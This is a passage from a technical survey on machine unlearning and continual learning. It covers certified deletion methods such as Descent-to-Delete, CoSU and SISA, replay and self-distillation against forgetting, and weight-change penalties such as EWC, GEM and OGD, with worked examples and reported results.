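
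The efficient version of Descent-to-Delete resumes training from a secret, noise-free copy of the weights that the owner keeps, which might still reveal deleted data to someone who broke into the server. Resuming from the published copy removes that risk, but the number of steps per request then grows, at most logarithmically, with the number of requests.

Deletion requests can also depend on the models already published, as when people ask for deletion because the latest model reveals something about them. The list of requests then contains information about earlier models, and so about the data used to train them. It is also unclear what to compare the result with, because some of those requests would never have been made without the deleted data. Neel and colleagues state that their basic method still works for such requests, but many other guarantees do not cover them.

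### Certifying one group at a time

In October 2026, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé proposed a different reference model in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*. After a fiftieth deletion request, the updated model is usually compared with one retrained without any of the fifty deleted groups. They instead compare it with the model that the same sequence of updates would have produced if the fiftieth group had never been in the data. Both models go through the other 49 deletions, so the noise has to hide only the fiftieth group.

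Benarroch and colleagues' method, CoSU, takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retained data after each request. Each step shrinks the gap between the actual and imagined sequences, and noise from earlier requests masks part of the remaining gap. They prove that, however many requests arrive, the noise per request stays bounded and the upper limit on excess loss levels off.

The test used 279,306 images of handwritten digits by 2,480 people, deleting all of one person's images at a time. The model was a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network. Accuracy was 88.4% before any deletion. Across 100 requests with $\varepsilon=0.5$, it averaged 81.0% with 5 gradient steps per request and 87.4% with 51 steps. Full retraining took 200 steps and kept accuracy at 88.3%. Adding enough noise during the original training to cover the largest contributor reduced accuracy to 76.6%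 from the start.

In a separate test with 50 single-image deletions, CoSU needed 5 steps per request, while Descent-to-Delete needed about 340 for similar accuracy. But CoSU offers a different guarantee, which certifies each deleted group separately. Each certificate remains valid after later requests, but together they do not guarantee that the final model resembles one retrained without any of the groups.

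The proof also assumes that requests are independent of one another and of the published models, that the owner keeps no secret copy, and that each new model replaces the old one. Benarroch and colleagues showed why independence matters by building a worst case from 16 copies of a mislabelled image. They measured leakage as how well an attacker could tell whether the copies had ever been in the data. When one request deleted all 16, leakage was 0.15, within the certified limit of 0.30. When eight separately certified requests deleted two each, it was 0.91. For an ordinary contributor, leakage stayed at or below 0.14 in both cases. Related requests, such as when everyone at an organisation leaves together, therefore need a joint certificate.

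### Deleting tasks while learning new ones

A model may also have to learn new tasks between deletions. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (June 2026), Hu, Duan and Zhang analyse this case for models that learn each task with a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2$ times the squared distance from the previous weights. Each deletion request removes one or more whole tasks.

Forgetting is useful here, because later training gradually erases the task that somebody wants deleted. If $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of the loss, the bound on what remains of a deleted task is multiplied by

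$$\rho=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

for every retained task learned since. With $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=1$, this factor is 0.8, and after ten tasks the bound has fallen to 11% of its starting value. One option is therefore to do nothing except add noise to cover the remainder. This needs no stored data and works well for old tasks, but recent ones require a lot of noise. A weaker penalty would erase deleted tasks faster, along with the tasks that should stay.

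The theory allows nonconvex losses, for which $\mu$ is negative, as long as $\lambda$ is larger than $-\mu$, but the bound can then grow too large to be useful. With $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=-1$, it grows by a factor of 4/3 with each task and is about 18 times its initial size after ten tasks. The theory also assumes known limits on the curvature in some region around the initial weights, and that all training and retraining stay inside that region.

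A second option stores the curvature and the weight change for each task and uses them to estimate the retrained weights. Hu and colleagues compared the two options on 30 image-recognition tasks. The stored-curvature method took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. Its final weights were 0.009 away from the retrained weights, compared with 0.084 for adding noise alone. The more accurate method used about six times as much memory as retraining, but a cruder estimate of the curvature avoided most of that memory use.

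The order of requests also mattered. In one comparison, deleting the same tasks in an order that went back past earlier deletions about doubled the final error. Both this error and Hu and colleagues' bound grow because every earlier correction has already influenced the tasks learned after it.

### Starting again instead of correcting

Error cannot accumulate if each update starts from weights that were never trained on the deleted data. According to *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), retraining from scratch is the only way to remove a person's data completely from many standard models. The computation required is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset times the number of requests.

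In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) reduced the retraining needed after a deletion with a method called SISA. It splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting an example affects only the model trained on its shard. SISA also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from just before the slice that contained the deleted example. Slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average when requests arrive one at a time.

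Waiting saves computation too, because one round of retraining can handle any number of requests. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards of a dataset with $N$ examples, handling them together requires retraining on an expected

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1S\right)^K\right)-K$$

examples. The table applies this and the corresponding formula for separate requests to a million examples and 20 shards, without slicing. The entries are millions of examples per pass of training.

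| Requests | Full retraining after each | SISA after each | One full retraining | One SISA update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Once a batch contains about three requests per shard, nearly every shard needs retraining, and SISA saves almost no computation over full retraining. Processing such a batch takes much less computation than handling its requests one by one, but the data continue to influence the model while the requests wait.

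SISA loses accuracy mainly at the start, because each model sees only part of the data. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 4.6 times faster on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting every shard from a model pretrained on public images made the loss much smaller on a similar task, but the deletion guarantee then covers only the data used after pretraining.

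### The distance to large language models

None of the certificates above covers a large language model trained in the usual way. The loss of such a model has no single lowest point that training reliably reaches, and the theories that allow nonconvex losses require limits on curvature that nobody has established for these models. The experiments also involved far fewer weights. Hu and colleagues trained 419,684 on top of a fixed image network, while a small language model today has several billion.

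The methods scale badly even if we ignore the convexity requirement. A full Hessian for 7 billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the noise added to every weight would have a total length about 440,000 times the gap it has to hide. Gradient descent on all the retained data would go through the pretraining text again for every request. SISA doesn't need convexity, but 20 shards would require 20 language models, each pretrained on a twentieth of the text, and all of them would have to run for every answer.

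Full retraining works for any model, and batching requests reduces the compute needed for each one. But the guarantee covers only the examples listed in the requests. If a person's address appears on 200 web pages and the request lists 150 of them, a model correctly retrained without those 150 can still learn the address from the other 50.

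## Training on old or self-generated data alongside the new

Retraining from scratch avoids forgetting because the old data stay in the training set. Replay gets much of the same protection by mixing a small sample of old examples, or generated substitutes for them, into the new training data.

### The replay step

The simplest version keeps a memory of old examples with their correct answers. For each update, the training program draws one batch from the new data and one from the memory, then follows the gradient of

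$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old examples. When a task ends, the program adds some of its examples to the memory. Some programs put both kinds of example in one batch instead. If a share $p$ of the batch is old, this amounts to $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, so a share of 1% gives the old data a weight of about 0.01.

If the memory represents the old data well, the replay gradient is close to $g_{\text{old}}$, and a small step changes the old loss by about

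$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}+\lambda\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the effect of the new data, which can raise or lower the old loss, and the second term, from replay, can only lower it. At a minimum of the old loss, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, so replay does nothing on the first step, but it starts to lower the old loss as soon as the new data have moved the weights.

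In the earlier two-input example, the weights start at $(1,0)$, the old input $(1,0)$ has a target of 1, and the new input $(0.6,0.8)$ has a target of 0. With a step size of 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the first step moves the weights to $(0.82,-0.24)$, as it would without replay. The old prediction is now 0.18 too low. On the second step, the new gradient is $(0.18,0.24)$ and the old one is $(-0.18,0)$. Their first components cancel, so only the second weight changes. The third step raises the first weight again, and training ends at $(1,-0.75)$, which fits both examples.

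With $\lambda=0.01$, training ends at the same weights but takes about 70 times as long. A small $\lambda$ is enough because the model can fit both examples. If they contradicted each other, or if the model lacked the capacity to fit both, $\lambda$ would determine which one it fit less well.

### A fixed memory and a growing list of tasks

A memory of 2,000 examples has room for 200 from each of 10 tasks, 20 from each of 100, or 2 from each of 1,000. The error in an average over $n$ random examples shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so with ten times as many tasks, the estimated gradient for each task is about three times as noisy. The tasks also share the replay batches, so with 32 old examples per batch and 100 earlier tasks, each task appears in roughly one batch in four.

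A network can memorise a handful of stored examples while forgetting the rest of the task, so accuracy on those examples is a poor measure of retention.

Storing a fixed number of examples per task avoids discarding examples from older tasks, but the memory grows with every task. If the program replays the whole memory during each new task, total replay grows with the square of the number of tasks, reaching 45 tasks' worth of stored examples after 10 tasks and 4,950 after 100.

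### Old outputs as training targets

Two methods from image recognition replaced the old answers with the old network's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) stores no old data. Before training on a new task, it runs the new images through the old network and records the outputs for the old tasks. A second loss term then penalises any departure from those outputs. If a bird classifier learns car models, for example, the method records the bird scores the classifier gives each car image and tries to keep them the same. This protects bird recognition only to the extent that the scores for car images depend on the weights that recognise birds.

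Dark Experience Replay (Buzzega and colleagues, 2020) does keep old examples, together with the raw scores $z$ that the network gave them at the time. It adds

$$\alpha\,\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

to the loss, where $h_\theta(x)$ are the current scores and $\alpha$ is a weight. The scores hold more information than a label. For a photograph of a husky, they also record that the network thought "wolf" was likely and "teapot" was not. The method picks its examples so that everything seen so far has an equal chance of being in the memory, and it therefore doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins.

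Training one model to match another's outputs is called distillation, and most recent work on language models uses some form of it.

### How little old text is enough

For language models, the amount of old data can be surprisingly small. Bethune and colleagues mixed between 0% and 5% of pretraining text into their fine-tuning runs. Their full law for the rise in loss on pretraining text adds the share of old text, $p$, to the earlier formula:

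$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}=A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,S\right)^{\alpha}}+E$$

As before, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $S$ is the number of weights. The constant $B$ depends on the new data and ranges from 263 to 9,135. In the formula, adding old text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger.

The table applies the fitted law to the smallest model (41 million weights) and 30 million fine-tuning tokens.

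| New data | Rise in old loss, no replay | With 1% old text | Equivalent increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 92 times |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 6 times |
| Program code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 16 times |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 4 times |

Every entry includes a constant, $E$, of between 0.05 and 0.06, which replay cannot remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Fine-tuning used a higher rate than the end of pretraining, which undoes some of the benefit of that final low-rate phase, and this would happen even if all the fine-tuning text were old.

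Replay barely changed the loss on new data and sometimes lowered it when new data were scarce. In one run with 1% old text, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens when it reached its lowest loss on the new data. Reusing a smaller pool of old text worked for short runs. In long runs, the model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

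These results measure average loss on general text. A sample of 600,000 tokens cannot include every rare fact or skill, so a model could lose some of them without much change in the average.

*MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters when a model retrains on old examples. Its method borrows from spaced repetition in human learning. Each stored example has a memory strength that decays with every training step, and decays faster if the model's loss on the example is high. Replaying the example resets its strength to 1 and slows later decay. The method picks examples with low strength more often and gradually lengthens the intervals between replays.

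They fine-tuned adapters on 11 tasks in sequence. The table shows the final share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B on four of them.

| Task | No replay | Replay at fixed intervals | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 62.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| School science questions | 38.5% | 43.2% | 56.9% |
| School mathematics | 54.0% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Hardest competition mathematics | 37.6% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

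On the news and school mathematics tasks, most of the gain came from using replay at all, regardless of schedule. The schedule mattered much more on the science questions. Replay at fixed intervals did not always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the news score was slightly lower with it than with no replay (76.8% against 78.1%). MSSR took about 5% more time than fixed-interval replay.

Lu and colleagues give two conflicting sets of figures on the effect of memory size, but both show diminishing returns. Going from 512 to 1,024 stored examples raised retention by at least 4.8 percentage points, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 raised it by at most 1.4.

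### Replay data from the model itself

The developers of most open language models don't publish the pretraining data, so others who fine-tune these models can't replay it. But a language model is trained to imitate its training text, so it can generate similar text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to generate the replay data. They gave it only a start-of-text marker and sampled one token after another.

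They compared two replay losses. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. If the frozen copy wrote the text, the two are closely related, because

$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p)=\text{constant}-\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\log p(x)\right]$$

and the last term, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss on text sampled from the old model. The two losses therefore have the same gradient on average, but the KL version is less noisy. Suppose the old model gives a word a probability of 70%, and the current model still does too. The KL gradient is then exactly zero. The next-token loss pushes the word's score up by 0.3 when the sample contains the word and down by 0.7 when it doesn't. These pushes cancel only over many samples.

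The smallest test used the toy model whose accuracy had collapsed over a sequence of four arithmetic and sorting tasks. This time, a frozen copy of the current model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new task. With this replay, the model showed no measurable forgetting, even though the experiment stored none of the original examples.

The second test used the 205-million-weight model from the LoRA comparison, training it first on educational web pages and then on mathematics. A KL penalty with $\lambda=10$ led to the least forgetting, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Using the next-token loss instead of the KL penalty was only slightly worse.

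In the third test, which is closest to ordinary practice, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the start marker, the fine-tuned model still wrote text that resembled pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. Marek and colleagues also tried the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, as a substitute for Llama's unpublished data.

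With either kind of text, the KL penalty nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy on general knowledge and science questions. The next-token loss on OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

The likely reason is that OLMo text is new data for Llama. Suppose Llama gives some word a probability of 70% after a certain phrase, and OLMo's text uses that word 40% of the time. The next-token loss pulls Llama towards 40%, so the replay becomes a second fine-tuning task that causes its own forgetting. The KL penalty takes its targets from the old model, so it pulls Llama towards 70% whatever word comes next in the text, though it still needs inputs that exercise the old skills. Marek and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it separately.

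Most of their experiments involved one new task, and the only sequence had four, so they say little about hundreds of updates.

### Learning a new task from the model's own answers

Training a model on its own output for the new task can also reduce forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Data that the current model generates is called on-policy.

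In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six general benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

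They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the model after it. Measuring it takes only questions from the new task and no old data. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

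The classifier shows why the methods differ. It first learned to recognise digits and clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so the model could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Suppose the old model, given an image of a 4, assigns probabilities of 50% to "4", 30% to "8" and 20% to "9". Rewarding its even answers moves the probabilities towards 62.5% for "4" and 37.5% for "8", which keeps their old proportions. The KL divergence from the old model is then 0.22. Supervised labels that are always "8" would also lead to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 1.20.

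Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the old model. The proof uses KL divergence from the new model to the old one. Their predictor of forgetting uses the opposite direction, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the classifier (93% and 96%).

They also calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Keeping old skills therefore seems to depend on which answers the model is trained on rather than on the training algorithm.

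### Disagreements about the cause

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same gap in models with up to 8 billion weights. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The answers used for supervised training came from a larger Llama model, and the losses are averages over tasks that were not part of the training.

| Task trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
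|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of these tests. Both papers also tested whether learning from wrong answers explains why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, a version that trained only on the model's correct answers forgot as little as the full method, while an offline method that included wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Both papers support the remaining explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it uses on-policy data, which the current model generates during training.

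Papers disagree about how KL divergence relates to forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the link does not always hold in their experiments. They also found that fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers to the training questions caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is awkward for the KL theory, because keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution closest to the original model's among those that are always correct, so training on them should have caused very little forgetting. One possible reason for the extra forgetting is that a finite set contains only a few answers per question, and repeated training pushes the model towards those answers instead of the whole distribution.

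Generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. This takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

Learning new facts from documents is harder because no program can score a news article as right or wrong. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on 5,000 invented news passages and on biomedical texts. Neither adding a KL penalty nor making the training data closer to the model's own output reduced forgetting much compared with plain fine-tuning. For one Qwen model, plain fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by more than 25.

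In their own method, a frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model then trains to make the same predictions without reading the beginning. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is the only loss, so no next-token loss conflicts with it. The model lost less than 5 points on each test and learned more of the new material.

### Self-distillation

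Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a similar idea for tasks with worked examples but no automatic scoring. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a question and a correct example answer, while another copy, the student, is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's.

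Self-distillation requires a teacher that is better than the student but still close to it. The teacher here is the same model with an example in its prompt. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with an example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved its performance on the earlier ones, while supervised fine-tuning lost much of it.

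The benefit of self-distillation depends on model size, because small models learn little from an example in the prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The student model also picked up some of the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

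Such habits can build up. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a similar method, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in that order. With a frozen teacher, the score on competition mathematics rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but was back at 34% after the fourth. Tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher's weights instead moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

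Wang and colleagues attribute the moving teacher's instability to a feedback loop in which the student copies the teacher's errors, and the teacher then picks them up from the student and passes them on again. In tests on mathematics alone, updating the teacher every ten steps instead of continuously raised the average score from 65% to 72%. But the version with a frozen teacher also forgot a lot, so the loop cannot be the only cause of forgetting.

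*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison covered training on a single task, programming. A method that does well on one update can evidently still do badly on a sequence of them.

### Cost, private data and deletion

Replay takes extra computation. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter the size of the new one. If computing a gradient takes twice as much work as making a prediction, this adds about a third to the computation used in training. That figure includes the frozen copy's predictions but not the work of generating the text. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training.

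Generated samples can also lose material over many rounds. If one document in 10,000 concerns some rare subject, a set of 5,000 generated documents has a 61% chance of containing none about it. The model may then forget part of the subject during that round. If the next round's samples come from the updated model, the subject will appear even less often, and nothing in the process restores it. Sampling from the original model every time avoids this, but that model was not trained on the later updates, so replaying their data requires a separate source.

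Stored real examples may contain personal or licensed data that the developer has no right to keep. Using generated text instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word.

Deletion requests make replay harder still. Removing the deleted examples from the replay memory is easy, and many unlearning methods already replay the retained set. But a frozen copy of the model from before the request still has the deleted information. If that copy generates a sample containing a deleted address, replaying the sample teaches the current model the address again. A KL penalty towards the old copy's predictions can do the same on any text where the address comes up. Even harmless samples from the old copy carry some influence of the deleted data, so strict deletion would require discarding them too.

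The safer choice is to freeze a new copy of the model after each deletion and use it for all later replay. With a KL penalty, the replay text can then come from any public source, so the developer doesn't need to keep the old data or the old model. But each new copy includes any damage the last deletion did, and later replay preserves that damage.

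## Limiting which weight changes are allowed

Replay protects old skills by training on them again. Another approach is to restrict how the weights can change while the model learns something new, using either a penalty that discourages harmful changes or a projection that rules them out.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Near a minimum of the old loss, a weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. A developer who stores the old weights and $H$ can discard the old data and use this expression in place of the old loss. But for most networks, the full Hessian is too large to store.

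Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made this practical with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which requires only gradients, and keeps one number per weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is an old input, $y$ is an answer drawn from the model's own predictions, and the gradient is taken at the old weights $\theta_A$. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in weight $i$ strongly affects the old predictions. Training on a new task $B$ then minimises

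$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\sum_iF_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}\right)^2$$

The penalty acts on each weight like a spring with stiffness $\lambda F_i$. In the earlier two-input example, the old input $(1,0)$ gives the first weight a Fisher value of 1 and the second 0. Training on the new input therefore ends with only the second weight changed, at $(1,-0.75)$, which fits both examples.

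Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which shares the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

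The original paper also reports training one network on ten Atari games, with up to one point per game for playing at human level. The total score stayed below one without EWC and rose well above one with it, though ten separate networks still did better. EWC may have fallen short because the Fisher information misses some weight directions that matter, since adding noise only to directions with low Fisher information still lowered the score.

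### Where the approximation fails

EWC keeps one Fisher value per weight, so its penalty ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old input is $(0.6,0.8)$, so the Fisher values are 0.36 and 0.64. Changing the weights by $(0.8,-0.6)$ doesn't affect the old prediction, while changing them by $(0.6,0.8)$ raises the old loss by 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the EWC penalty is similar for both changes: 0.23 for the harmless one and 0.27 for the harmful one.

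The approximation also fails far from the old weights. For example, suppose a classifier with a single weight $w$ gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=4.6$ the probability is 99%, and the loss curve is almost flat, with a curvature of 0.0099. If a new task pushes $w$ to −4.6, the probability falls to 1% and the loss rises by 4.6. The quadratic formula predicts a rise of only 0.42, because it uses the starting curvature throughout.

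Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found a further problem in a version of EWC that uses the correct training labels instead of answers drawn from the model. When the model is confident in the correct label, the Fisher value is too small. For the classifier above, it is $(1-0.99)^2=0.0001$, so the penalty for moving $w$ to −4.6 is 0.004, about a thousand times too small. A larger $\lambda$ could compensate if every value were too small by the same factor, but the factor depends on the model's confidence, which varies between examples.

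Their remedy is to multiply all the class scores by −1 while computing the Fisher values. The model then appears confidently wrong, and the value in the example rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. The new value no longer approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the case for using it depends on experiments.

A network learned 100 classes of small photographs, split evenly into tasks, by training on one task after another without storing old images. The table shows its final accuracy when choosing among all 100 classes. Memory Aware Synapses, a related penalty, discourages changes to weights that strongly affect the size of the network's outputs.

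| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.8% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 29.5% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| EWC with reversed scores | 46.9% | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Perfect on the newest task, zero on the others | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Ordinary EWC did about as well as a network that retains only its latest task. The revised version did much better, but its accuracy also fell steeply as the number of tasks grew.

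EWC scores much higher in easier tests, where the network is told which task each image comes from. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, ran such a test with the same 100 classes split into ten tasks, so the network had to choose among only ten classes for each image. EWC reached 68.8%, compared with 79.6% for training on all the tasks together. EWC therefore seems to preserve distinctions within a task much better than distinctions between classes learned at different times.

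### How penalties accumulate

After several tasks, a developer can add up one penalty for each, as *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) does in its statement of EWC:

$$\frac\lambda2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}(\theta-\theta_k)^\top F^{(k)}(\theta-\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights after task $k$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts early tasks more than once. The weights after task B already reflect a penalty for moving away from task A, so a spring attached to them protects A as well.

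Suppose three tasks have their lowest losses when a single weight is 0, 3 and 6, each with a curvature of 1, and $\lambda=1$. The total loss is lowest at the average, 3. Training on the first two tasks in turn gives 0 and then 1.5. With separate penalties centered on 0 and 1.5, training on the third task moves the weight to 2.5, which gives the first task half the influence and the second only a sixth. Huszár's correction uses one penalty, centered on the latest weights, with the summed curvature of all the earlier tasks. It moves the weight to 3.

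The summed stiffness can only grow. If every task adds 1, the second task moves the weight half of the way to its preferred value, and the hundredth moves it 1% of the way. That is right if all the tasks still matter equally, but it means that a late correction barely moves the weight, even when it should override earlier training. Online EWC gradually reduces old penalties. If each task's stiffness shrinks by 10% with every later task, the total levels off at 10, and a new task can always move the weight about 9% of the way.

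### Strengthening the penalty over time

Growing stiffness can also be useful. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, studied linear regression tasks picked at random from a fixed pool, assuming that one set of weights fits them all. Their penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda_t}2\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2$, with equal stiffness for every weight. For inputs scaled to length at most 1 and $k$ updates in all, they set

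$$\lambda_t=\frac{13}3\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2}$$

and proved that the expected loss is at most $20D^2/(k+1)$, where $D$ is the starting distance to a joint solution. This matches the best possible rate, $1/k$. The best constant penalty they found gives $5D^2\ln k/k$. After 1,000 updates, the two bounds are $0.020D^2$ and $0.035D^2$.

The schedule works because fitting one task can disturb the others. Later updates can repair damage done early in the sequence, so early corrections can be large, but damage from the final updates would remain in the finished model. Reducing the number of gradient steps per task over time has the same effect as strengthening the penalty and has the same guarantee.

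This works poorly for update requests that must take effect at once. For a single-example task with an input of length 1, an update removes $1/(1+\lambda_t)$ of the current error. Over 1,000 updates, that share falls from 19% at the start to 10% halfway through and 0.05% at the end, so by the end the model hardly responds to the newest request. The developer also has to know the number of updates in advance. Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the $1/k$ rate requires a penalty, and Dereziński and Dong proved in 2026 that it does not.

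### Projecting gradients

The method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed, gradient episodic memory (GEM), stores examples from every earlier task but does not train on them in the usual way. For each new batch, it computes the new gradient $g$ and the gradient $g_k$ of each earlier task's loss on the stored examples. If any inner product $g^\top g_k$ is negative, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that avoids interference with every earlier task, which *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) writes as

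$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\lVert\tilde g-g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde g^\top g_k\ge0\ \text{ for every earlier task }k$$

With one earlier task, the solution is to subtract the conflicting part. If $g=(1,-2)$ and $g_{\text{old}}=(0.6,0.8)$, their inner product is −1. Since $g_{\text{old}}$ has length 1, the projection is

$$\tilde g=(1,-2)-(-1)\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.6,-1.2)$$

which is at right angles to $g_{\text{old}}$. The inner product of $\tilde g$ with $g$ is 4, compared with 5 for $g$ with itself, so the new loss still falls 80% as fast.

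At a minimum of the old loss, however, the old gradients are zero, so GEM does not constrain the first step.

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) protects the old predictions instead. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) take a sample of each task's examples when the task ends and compute the gradient of the correct class's score for each one. They make these gradients orthogonal to one another and store the resulting directions. During later tasks, they subtract from every new gradient its components along all the stored directions.

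In the two-input example, the gradient of the old prediction is $(1,0)$. The first new gradient is $(0.36,0.48)$, and removing its component along $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,0.48)$. Training then changes only the second weight until it reaches the joint solution.

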